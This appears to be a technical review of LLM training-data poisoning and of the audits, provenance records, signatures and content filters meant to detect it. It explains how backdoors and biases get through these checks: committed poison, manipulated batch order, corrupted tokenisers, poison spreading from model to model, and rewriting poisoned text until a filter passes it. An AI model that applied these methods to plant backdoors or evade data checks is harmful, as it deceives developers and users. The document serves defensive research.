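| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Most of the committee, and the limit on differences | 14% when checking 5% of the run | 24.9 million trained parameters in a 4-billion-parameter model |

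Only Open-1B covers pretraining, and it is far smaller than the leading commercial models. A company training one of those models would probably not accept a fivefold slowdown, but it might be willing to run exact replay on its own hardware, as in *ReplayAudit*.

The client also has to check that the audited model is the one it receives. If the provider delivers the weights, the client can hash them and compare the result with the final hash in the log. Someone who uses a model through a website never receives the weights, so the provider could pass an audit with one model and serve its customers another.

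## Poison that the log records correctly

A training run can pass all of these audits and still produce a poisoned model if the dataset already contained the poison when it was hashed (committed poison). *ReplayAudit* declares this case out of scope but includes it in a simulation as a negative control, a case where a working test should find nothing.

The simulation covered six kinds of attack plus committed poison. The team also varied the number of affected steps, how the auditor chose steps and whether the checker lacked one of its rules, and ran 500 simulated audits for each of the 1,260 combinations. The auditor never caught committed poison. Checking every step would not have helped, because no step departs from the agreed procedure. This makes k zero in the formula for catching a bad step, so P is also zero.

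The simulation counts a step as bad only if the provider broke the rules, so no other result was possible. The team did not train a model on poisoned text for this test.

The auditor is still right to accept a run on poisoned data, because the audit checks whether the provider trained on the client's dataset as agreed. If that dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, which can be enough for a backdoor, a provider that trains on all 250 has done its job. Rejecting the run would blame the provider for the client's mistake. A provider that noticed the poison and left it out without telling the client would fail the audit, because its batches would no longer match the client's dataset.

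### One comment, from web page to model

Suppose someone posts a short question and answer as a comment on a recipe blog, claiming that one car maker's vehicles break down far less often than a rival's. That comment could end up in a training set. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they planted, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for layout, language and quality. A planted comment on a page that accepts comments therefore had about a 4% chance of reaching the training set. Genuine comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

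If this comment gets through, a careful developer's records might look like this:

| Stage | What the developer records | What a later check confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The page's address, the time and a hash of the page | Nobody has altered the saved page |
| Extraction and filtering | A hash of the resulting text, and the filter settings | The same filters produce the same text |
| Assembling the dataset | A Merkle root of all the documents | The page belongs to the dataset |
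| Training | The documents in the batch, and hashes of the weights before and after | Replaying the step gives the same weights |
| Delivery | A hash of the final weights | The client received the model that came out of training |

Every entry is true, and every check passes. The same would happen to a malicious Wikipedia edit timed to land just before a snapshot.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from text meant to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of false claims like the one about cars. If a false claim survived, the developer would hash the version written by its own software.

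### Poison from outside the log

A company's log usually starts when its own work starts. If the company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, the log might begin with a hash of that model's weights. In *ReplayAudit*, the client and provider agree on this hash beforehand, which stops the provider from substituting a cheaper or malicious model. The hash doesn't help if the agreed model already has a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, so the log could accurately describe clean data and honest training while the finished model still responds to the backdoor's trigger.

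Text written by another model raises a similar problem. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a poisoned model passes its poison on to models that train on its answers. It usually passes on very little, because the poison appears only when a question mentions the attacker's topic, such as a politician the model was poisoned to praise. In the public question sets the study examined, at most 0.24% of questions touched on the attacker's topics, and less than 0.1% of the model's answers contained poison.

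They then designed an attack that spreads from one model to another. The attacker finds a phrase that is common in ordinary answers and can lead into many continuations, then inserts the poisoned sentence after it, with linking words to make it fit. A model trained on these examples inserts the sentence into answers about unrelated subjects. When the team trained a second model on those answers, the attack worked about as well on it as on the first. A log for the second model would correctly record who wrote the answers and what the answers contained.

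A reviewer or filter might find the inserted sentences, but other traits can pass between models without any visible sign in the text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, for example, lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This worked even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

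The effect seems to have limits. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers have not observed it when the two models come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning. If that is right, many companies would still be exposed. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the preference came from an instruction, not the weights, so a hash of the model that wrote the paraphrases would not have revealed it. Developers who train on such text should record the instructions along with the model's hash.

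*Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) treats poisoned human feedback as a separate route from poisoned training data. A log can prove that a rater chose answer B on a certain day, but not that B was better or that the rater thought so.

Bad-faith contributions may not make the model noticeably worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied people who add examples, rather than ratings, to a shared dataset to extract other contributors' data. Most of the poisoned models' scores were close to the clean models' scores. The largest drops were 2.3 to 2.9 points in BLEU, a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A developer who checked only whether the new data had harmed overall quality would probably have accepted it.

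Attackers can also change the software instead of the data. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) lists altered training algorithms and corrupted tokenisers as ways to attack a model. A tokeniser converts text into the numbered tokens that the model reads. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes replacing the tokeniser with one that handles most words normally but converts chosen words into the wrong tokens. For example, the model might receive the token for "safe" whenever a user types "dangerous". The attack requires no training, so someone could carry it out after the last entry in the training log. The user would notice only by comparing the tokeniser file with a hash recorded earlier.

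If an employee adds a malicious line to the training code before anyone hashes it, replaying the training run won't expose it, because the auditor's computer runs the same line and gets the same poisoned weights. To catch it, somebody has to read the code, or write a separate version from the published description and check whether it gives the same result.

### A compromised logging machine

In all these cases, the log is accurate but incomplete. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the log can also put false entries in it. In *ReplayAudit*'s test on a 7-billion-parameter model, a false report at step 19 gave the loss as 1.567 when it was 1.317. The record containing the false number was properly hashed and linked into the log.

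The team also calculated that if a provider replaced the reported numbers at five bad steps with ordinary-looking ones, an auditor who concentrated on suspicious steps would have to pick 92 of the 200 steps for a 90% chance of choosing a bad one. An auditor who picked at random would need 74.

A more careful intruder could leave the logging software alone and tamper with the storage system so that it supplies the clean file to the logging software and a poisoned one to the training program. The log would then contain the correct hash of a file that was not used in training. An auditor who replayed the affected steps with the clean file would get different weights from those of the original run. A simpler check would be for the training program to hash each batch after loading it, using the same copy in memory that it trains on.

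### Clean examples in a harmful order

Someone with this kind of access may not need poisoned files. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) damaged models by changing only the order of ordinary training examples. They point out that the attack could run in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the program that selects examples, and that different organisations may control these.

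Order matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient. For batch A the gradient is w − 1, and for batch B it is 3(w + 1):

A, then B: 0 → 0.1 → −0.23
B, then A: 0 → −0.3 → −0.17

For small updates, the difference between the two results is approximately

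η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where η is the learning rate, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and H_A and H_B describe how quickly each gradient changes as the weights move. Here this is 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06, which is exactly the gap between −0.23 and −0.17. In a random order, these small differences tend to cancel out over many steps. An attacker chooses an order in which they add up.

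In Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the attacker only observes during the first pass through the data, training a small model of its own on the same examples to learn which ones are hard for that model. It then supplies the examples in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. Reordering whole batches cut an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%, and regrouping the examples into different batches reduced it to little better than guessing. For a small news-article classifier, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, but regrouping lowered accuracy from 90.9% to between 57% and 89%.

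The researchers also planted backdoors using only clean examples. The attacker works out how a poisoned batch would change the weights, then searches for clean examples that would change them in nearly the same way. The researchers sampled 300 random batches and used the closest match. A trigger resembling a flag then worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model's weights, and on at most 68% when they couldn't. With training images that contained the trigger, it worked on over 99%. A trigger made of nine white lines worked on at most 34%, compared with about 11% in a normal model.

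A hash of the dataset can't expose a manipulated batch order, because no example has changed. A log of the batches may not expose it either. If the provider truthfully records the order it used, a replay will give the same weights and the audit will pass. To detect the manipulation, the auditor needs to know what order the provider should have used.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose calculating the order from the data:

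seed = H(H(example 1) ‖ H(example 2) ‖ … ‖ r)

A public random number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Anyone with the hashes and r can repeat the calculation, so an auditor can check whether the provider used the correct order. Changing one bit of one example changes the order completely, which makes it very hard to design examples for a particular place in the sequence.

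The provider chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run more than one experiment. This gives it about 4.3 billion orders to choose from. Very few are likely to be useful to an attacker, but the client could remove the choice by taking r from a public source of randomness after the provider has committed to the dataset. Donaghy and colleagues' Open-1B also fixes the order in advance, using a seed and the dataset's manifests.

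Choi and colleagues say their method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates some of its training data during training. This includes training an LLM with a reward model. *ReplayAudit* lists manipulated randomness among the attacks a provider might attempt but does not simulate it.

Later work has had mixed results on how dangerous these attacks are. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) put a short run of harmfully ordered examples at the start of training and found that the models lost only a modest amount of accuracy and continued to learn. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, found a much larger effect on a small model learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, while reshuffling the same examples on every pass led to 0.30%. A third fixed order, designed to be harmful, prevented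 learning entirely. The successful runs took hundreds of passes through the same data. LLM pretraining usually involves far fewer, so the effect may not carry over.

Studies of LLMs have mostly looked at the order of harmful examples. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) examined ten question-and-answer pairs that made models comply with harmful requests, and found that shuffling them made the attack much weaker. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their backdoor worked best with the poisoned examples spread evenly through training. If the poison came at the beginning, further clean training removed nearly all of its effect. An attacker who concentrates poison in a few steps to avoid a random audit may therefore get a weaker backdoor. None of these studies planted a backdoor in an LLM with clean examples alone.

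### What buyers may wrongly conclude

Suppose a bank buys a fine-tuned model whose training log has passed an audit. Before the audit, the bank estimated a 2% chance that the logged dataset was poisoned and a 2% chance that the provider had secretly used other data. If the audit catches 90% of providers that secretly use other data, a pass lowers the second risk to about 0.2%. The first risk stays at 2% because a poisoned dataset passes as easily as a clean one. The combined risk falls from about 4% to 2.2%, but a manager who sees the word "verified" may assume it is close to zero and cancel tests that could have found a backdoor.

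The papers on these systems describe the limits fairly clearly. *ReplayAudit* explains that a passed audit shows only that the checked parts of a run agree with the sealed records, not that the whole history is correct or the model is good. Donaghy and colleagues describe their audit as a way to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data, and acknowledge that it does not remove biases from the model. A salesperson summarising the audit for a customer could easily leave these limits out, and a regulator could mistake a verified log for proof that a model is safe.

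An audit certificate would be less misleading if it listed the hashes of the dataset, base model and code, the share of steps the auditor replayed, and any tests run on the data's content. If the last field were blank, the bank would know to run its own tests.

A verified log still helps narrow down the cause of a backdoor. Suppose the bank later finds one, and the only possible explanations are poison in the committed dataset and undeclared training data. Before the audit, the two were equally likely. Now poison in the committed dataset is about ten times as likely, or roughly 91% to 9%, so the bank should search that dataset before accusing the provider. If an auditor had replayed every step exactly, with the agreed data and code, the bank could rule out undeclared training data altogether.

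A backdoor in Open-1B would have even fewer possible sources, because Gensyn trained the model from scratch and published the data. If auditors had replayed the whole run, the backdoor would have to come from the published documents or from the training software and its settings. An attacker who had got 250 documents into that dataset could no longer remove them without changing the hashes, and anyone could search for them with filters developed after the model was trained.

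## Provenance: recording who supplied the data

Provenance is information about where data came from, who supplied it and how it was changed. Developers often keep it in the same log as their hashes, which makes it easy to confuse with tamper evidence, the property of a record that lets people detect changes to it.

Suppose a developer keeps a spreadsheet listing the supplier and delivery date of every file in a fine-tuning set. The spreadsheet records provenance, but an employee who wants to hide a poisoned delivery can change "Contractor A" to "Contractor B" undetected. Another developer hashes the same files and publishes the Merkle root, but doesn't record who supplied them. Nobody can alter those files unnoticed, but if one turns out to be poisoned, the developer won't know whose other deliveries to check.

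*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, similarly distinguishes between types of signed claims about a model. An integrity claim contains the model's hash, and a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. The paper also allows claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The signature on any of these claims shows who made it, but the reader has to decide whether to believe the signer. If a claim proves false, the reader can stop trusting that signer, but may already have trained on the signer's data.

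### Following a dataset through Atlas

Atlas, the system that Spoczynski and colleagues proposed, puts provenance into a tamper-evident log. It creates a signed record each time someone turns one dataset or model into another. Suppose an insurance company hires a cloud provider to clean 50,000 customer conversations and fine-tune a model on them. With Atlas, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The log stores the expected hashes of the conversations, the base model and the provider's software.
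2. When the conversations reach the provider, Atlas hashes them and compares the result with the log.
3. The cleaning program runs in a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor, while Atlas records what the program does to the data.
4. When the program finishes, Atlas hashes the cleaned dataset and writes a record of the inputs, the output and the software. It signs the record with a key generated in the protected hardware.
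5. The provider trains the model in the same way. The training record includes the hash of the cleaning record, so it also commits to what happened to the data earlier.
6. Atlas adds both records to an append-only Merkle tree that verifiers can read.
7. Before the company uses the model, a verifier checks the signatures and hashes, then checks that each program ran as expected, and finally follows the links back as far as its own rules require.

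If the provider swapped the cleaned dataset for a poisoned one before training, the hashes would no longer match. If it ran a different cleaning program that added poison, the record would show that the wrong program had been run.

Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log can also expose a producer that leaves out one of its sources. This works only for steps that run under Atlas, so the log would have no record of documents that an employee of the insurance company mixed in before step 1.

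The team built a prototype and used it while fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, mostly for writing the records. The time to check a model grew in proportion to its size, and the team cut it by up to half by running checks in parallel and reusing earlier results. They describe these measurements as preliminary. They did not add poisoned data to test whether Atlas would catch it. They also note that secure hardware was harder to use with GPUs, which do most of the computation in LLM training.

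Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI*, a tool based on the paper, can create and sign manifests for datasets and models. Its developers warn that version 0.3.0 is not meant for production use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since started a group to extend Atlas, according to its *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). Sharif has drafted an internet standard for a longer chain that would run from the training data to each answer the model gives.

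### Rejecting data because of its source

Source records can help prevent poisoning if the developer uses them to decide which data to leave out. The simplest way is to keep a list of approved suppliers and refuse any delivery without a valid signature from one of them. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that organisations could apply a similar rule to finished models and reject any trained on data they do not trust. These rules exclude untrusted sources, but an approved supplier can still deliver poisoned data.

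In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues designed a way to find such suppliers automatically. They reasoned that an attacker usually controls only some of the sources, so if one example from a source is poisoned, the others probably are too. For each source in turn, their method trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that source, then tests both on examples known to be clean. If the model trained without the source does better, the method discards everything that source supplied.

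Earlier methods tested one example at a time, but a single poisoned example may change the model too little to measure. Testing whole sources makes the effect easier to see and needs far fewer training runs.

If no examples are known to be clean, the developer has to test the models on data from the same sources as the training data, so a poisoner can distort the test too. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this with a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no label from a number. In the honest data, numbers above 0 were more likely to have the label "yes". One source supplied 30 false examples labelled "no", which moved the model's dividing line from about 0 to 2.84. Removing them from the training data moved the line back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test data still contained false examples from the same source. The team needed the source records to know which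 test examples to remove. After they removed them, accuracy rose to 93% and the method correctly identified the source as poisoned.

The main experiments used clean test examples and support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier. In one, 12 simulated sensors supplied 1,000 training examples, and two of the sensors sent only poisoned data. With no defence, the poison cut accuracy by about 20%. The method needed at least 120 clean examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing all the poison.

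They also varied the share of sensors that sent poison. These are the accuracies when each sensor supplied 50 examples:

| Sensors sending poison | No defence | Testing by source | Testing single examples | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
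| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 91.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Testing by source helped a lot when 20% to 50% of the sensors were compromised, though it fell well short of removing all the poison. When 10% were compromised, it was worse than no defence, probably because wrongly rejecting one honest sensor throws away 50 good examples. The results were also erratic. It did better at 50% than at 30%, but in another test, with 100 examples per sensor, it didn't help at all once half the sensors were compromised.

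Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on LLM training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) comes closest, but it looked at individual examples rather than sources, and toxic language rather than planted poison. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens and used a standard method to estimate which examples contributed most to toxic answers. They then removed those examples and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%, so they developed a different method.

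Baracaldo and colleagues' method would take a lot of compute for an LLM, because testing 100 suppliers would require about 100 extra training runs. Donaghy and colleagues spent 29.5 days training Open-1B, so 100 runs of that length would take about eight years on the same servers. The method is more practical for fine-tuning, where runs are short and the developer often has a list of contractors.

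Even there, comparing models trained with and without a source would probably miss a backdoor. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wants to make the model less accurate overall. Wan and colleagues' "James Bond" backdoor did not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, so models trained with and without the poisoned source would have scored about the same. The scores would differ only if the test included the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

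A developer could also limit how much data any one supplier contributes, which doesn't require judging the content. If each contractor could supply at most 20 fine-tuning examples, an attacker who needed 90 would have to control at least five contractors. This would help only if the developer checked that the contractors were different people.

### What government agencies recommend

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI data in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

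The NSA recommends that the original version of a dataset carry a digital signature and that anyone who revises it sign their revision. Suppose a contractor signs 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, and an engineer at the developer then corrects 40 of the answers and signs the new version. If one of those 40 answers turns out to contain a trigger, the developer can compare the two versions to see who added it. The guidance also calls for signature methods that future quantum computers could not break, because otherwise someone might eventually forge old signatures.

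The guidance asks organisations to log the path that data takes through an AI system and to keep the history in a signed, append-only ledger. The aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". Signing the ledger doesn't achieve this unless someone other than its operator keeps copies of its head hashes. The guidance accepts that organisations may have to delete old material. If the ledger contains only hashes, they can delete a document and leave its entry in place.

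NSA advises organisations to inspect a dataset for harmful material before accepting it, and then to sign it as they take it in. It also suggests using authoritative sources where possible and requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of *known* compromised data. A supplier that never looked for poison could honestly sign such a certificate. NSA's stated ideal, in which suppliers explain how they filtered the data and provide test results showing how well the filters worked, would be more useful.

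The guidance also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and how they edited it, attached to the file. It cautions that these records can't show whether the content is true.

### Signing models and datasets

Companies have made more progress on signing finished models than on recording the data behind them. A developer who signs with a single long-lived key has to protect it for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source project that provides tools for signing software, describes a way to avoid this in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. When training finishes, the training program proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log. If an employee signs an unauthorised model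 in the company's name, the company can find the entry if someone checks the log.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for these signatures. The publisher hashes every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokeniser, and signs the whole list of hashes at once. The list can include datasets, but in June 2025 the team was still planning to add a way to record the sources of the training data. A user could therefore confirm who published a model from a valid signature and still not know what data it was trained on.

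A company that signs a model only at publication may sign weights that an insider altered after training. The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing as soon as possible after training and checking the signature just before loading the model.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's site Kaggle also supports the signing format, and IBM and Cohere have since adopted model signing. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that people could sign their uploads to Hugging Face, but the site did not publish their public keys. Others could see whether Hugging Face had marked a signature as verified, but they couldn't check it themselves.

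OpenSSF's developers worried that signing every step might leave a model with more files of signed claims than files of its own, so they proposed a format that keeps the claims together. Adoption of signing is still uneven. The abstract of an October 2026 talk at an OpenSSF event describes AI models as still outside the established systems for tracking software (OpenSSF, 2026). The problems it lists are unsigned models, scattered source records, unverifiable training environments, and histories that someone could alter unnoticed.

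Many public datasets lack even basic source information. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that, on popular hosting sites, over 70% of datasets had no licence information and more than half of the licence labels were wrong. A developer who copied these details into a tamper-evident log would preserve the mistakes, although a wrong licence doesn't mean the data is poisoned.

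### Trusted sources that deliver poison

Developers could rank sources by how much they trust them. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists signals they might use, such as how often others cite a source and which institution its author belongs to. But these signals describe a source's past, and an attacker can take over a source that has a good reputation. An attacker can acquire a domain's reputation by buying the domain after it expires, or a university's reputation by stealing its password and signing key.

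An attacker may be able to poison training data by posting comments on websites, without taking any of them over. A newspaper's articles and the comments below them share a domain, so a record that lists only domains gives them the same source. If an attacker posts one comment on each of 250 websites, no site contributes more than one poisoned document. Removing any one site from the training data would make almost no difference, so Baracaldo and colleagues' method would keep them all. Rejecting all 250 sites would throw away a great deal of good text along with the comments.

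Recording the author of each comment would help in principle, but most web text has no signature from its author. A developer who accepted only signed text would lose most of the web, and attackers could sign their comments too. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, recommends signatures and source tracking against poisoning. But it describes the problem as open for large LLM datasets, because they draw on too many sources for developers to verify each one.

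An honest supplier can unknowingly sign poisoned data. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. But it also suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails, which seems far too strong. A signature can clear a producer if someone else altered the model after release, but if the producer trained on poisoned data, the signature is evidence that the producer made the poisoned model.

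## Data validation: inspecting what the data says

Data validation means inspecting the content of data for errors or attacks before training on it. Developers need this step to find poison because a valid signature doesn't show whether the text it covers is poisoned. Many of the usual filters were designed to remove junk, so they catch poison only when it looks like junk.

### Copies and badly written text

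Deduplication removes repeated documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage process. The software hashes each document to find exact copies, then uses MinHash, a quick method, to find pairs of possible near-copies. Finally, it counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document in each pair into the other. The developers accept that this sometimes removes documents that aren't copies, to keep the process fast.

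MinHash compares short runs of words. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset, uses runs of five. Suppose s is the share of all the runs in two documents that appear in both. The software computes 112 numbers for each document, in 14 groups of eight, such that two documents have probability s of agreeing on any one number. It treats them as near-copies if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group:

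P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance of a match is about 92% if two documents share 80% of their runs, and about 5% if they share 50%. Deduplication would reduce 250 identical comments to one, but an attacker could avoid this by rewording each comment.

Some website owners who oppose AI training already serve generated pages to AI crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for these pages in Common Crawl. One blogger's software had served the same pages under many addresses, so the 179 copies in the archive contained only 55 different documents. The archive also held 14 documents from Poison Fountain, a service that responds to every request with new text or code containing deliberate errors, and all 14 were different.

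Zhang and colleagues collected more of Poison Fountain's code and ran it through the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, even though two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples the team checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. Poison Fountain's ordinary text passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the filters. It usually failed because of a rule about how many words contain letters, which rejects real technical documentation even more often. The team did not train a model on Poison Fountain's data, so it may be harmless. But they also tested three published attacks that work on models, and the filters passed the poisoned and clean versions at similar rates.

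Perplexity filters remove text to which a language model assigns low probability. They can catch gibberish and strange triggers, but poison written by a language model is often fluent. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary answers, so a filter would tend to remove the ordinary ones first. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) found that any threshold strict enough to remove most of the poison would also remove most of the clean text. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) had a similar result with worked reasoning examples.

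Poisoned answers are sometimes easier for a model to predict than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) briefly trained a model on poisoned data and then measured its error on each answer. On all three datasets, the error was lower on almost every poisoned answer than on the clean ones. Removing the answers with the smallest errors would have caught nearly all of the poison, but removing those with the largest errors would have missed it. A developer would have to know in advance which answers to remove.

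Simple filters work on crude poison. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, though the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

### Clusters, rare words and AI reviewers

Other methods compare examples with one another using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Poisoned examples that resemble each other may form a separate cluster. This approach fails if the poison consists of normal examples on a normal topic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* used such data to test three detectors of unusual text and a language model acting as a reviewer, and most configurations found no poison.

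*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how each example would change the model. A poisoned example has to teach the normal task and also link the trigger to the attacker's response, so the researchers expected its gradient to spread over more directions than a clean example's. In tests on question-and-answer data in which one example in ten was poisoned, their method caught every poisoned example. They compared it with two clustering methods, GraCeFul, which groups gradients, and CUBE, which groups the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning on data filtered by any of the three methods almost never produced a working backdoor. However, every attack made the model add the same malicious link to its answers, and a less uniform attack might be harder to find.

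In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for patterns that poisoning depends on, such as the same phrase attached to very different pictures. They tested the method on images with captions, not on text alone. It failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it threw away data from datasets that contained no poison.

A developer can also search for rare triggers by comparing how often each word appears in the new dataset and in a trusted one. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transfer*. It caught every poisoned example in a published backdoor attack with the made-up trigger "BadMagick", but none in another published attack that used ordinary text about Israeli dishes. A language model that reviewed the examples caught all the poison in both datasets, but for the dishes dataset the researchers had told it how the attack worked.

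An AI reviewer can do more if it has tools. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning data and access to the model before and after training. The reviewer could read examples, request summaries of the whole dataset, run code and query both models. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks that ordinary content filters had missed, including ones that hid harmful text in a cipher. In some audits, the reviewer worked out the cipher from the data, wrote a harmful request in it, and got a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model.

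These error rates come from the tests that measured both kinds of mistake. The clean-data figures for CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry are calculated from the accuracy scores the team reported for one dataset.

| Method | Poison caught | Clean data flagged | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 2.8% | Up to 5% | Exam questions |
| Perplexity (*Thought-Transfer*) | 15% | 18% | Reasoning examples |
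| CUBE (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | About 20% | Questions and answers |
| GraCeFul (Zhao and colleagues) | 89% | About 0% | Questions and answers |
| GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | About 9% | Questions and answers |
| *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% | Images with captions |
| Word counts (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | "BadMagick" backdoor |
| AI reviewer (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 6% | "BadMagick" backdoor |
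| AI reviewer with tools (Egler and colleagues) | 56.2% of harmful jobs | 1% of harmless jobs | Whole fine-tuning jobs |

The 1% in the last row comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

### When most alarms are false

Poison made up a tenth or more of the data in several of these tests. In a pretraining set it may be far rarer, and then even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones:

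Poisoned documents flagged: 0.9 × 250 = 225
Clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000
Share of flagged documents that are poisoned: 225 / 100,225 ≈ 0.22%

Only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned. If the filter had the 6% false-positive rate of the AI reviewer in the table, it would flag six million clean documents.

These errors are acceptable for a developer who deletes everything the filter flags. They lose 0.1% of their data, and 25 poisoned documents remain, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Finding out whether anyone attacked is much harder. At one minute per document, a person would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read everything the filter flagged. Counting the flags wouldn't reveal an attack either, because a clean dataset of this size would produce about 100,000 flags, a number that would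 typically vary by about 300 through chance alone, and the poisoned documents would add only 225.

Attackers can also plant more poison to make up for what a filter removes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) calculate in *AI Integrity* that an attacker would need 1,000 times as much poison to get past a filter that caught 99.9% of it, and that this would still be only 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let too much through. But at the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker posting web comments would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000.

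This assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random. An attacker with a copy of the filter could keep rewriting a document until it passed, so they wouldn't need to plant extra ones. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work among teams so that few employees understand the whole process.

### Phantom Transfer

Some poison is hard to filter out even when the developer knows exactly what the attacker did. The poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, are short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday questions. A model trained on them becomes biased in favor of a particular person, country or religion, although the answers seem unrelated to that subject.

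Draganov and colleagues tested four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, then asked each model 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. Most of the models trained on poisoned data named it much more often, even when a different company's model had written the answers in that data. The attack also worked to varying degrees on versions of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

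The team tried 11 defences on the data, including word counts, AI reviewers, four methods based on embeddings, having another model paraphrase every answer, and a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. In the strictest tests, the team told the AI reviewer the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the poison, but the reviewer still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Neither the reviewers nor the word counts flagged poisoned data at a much higher rate than they would have flagged clean data.

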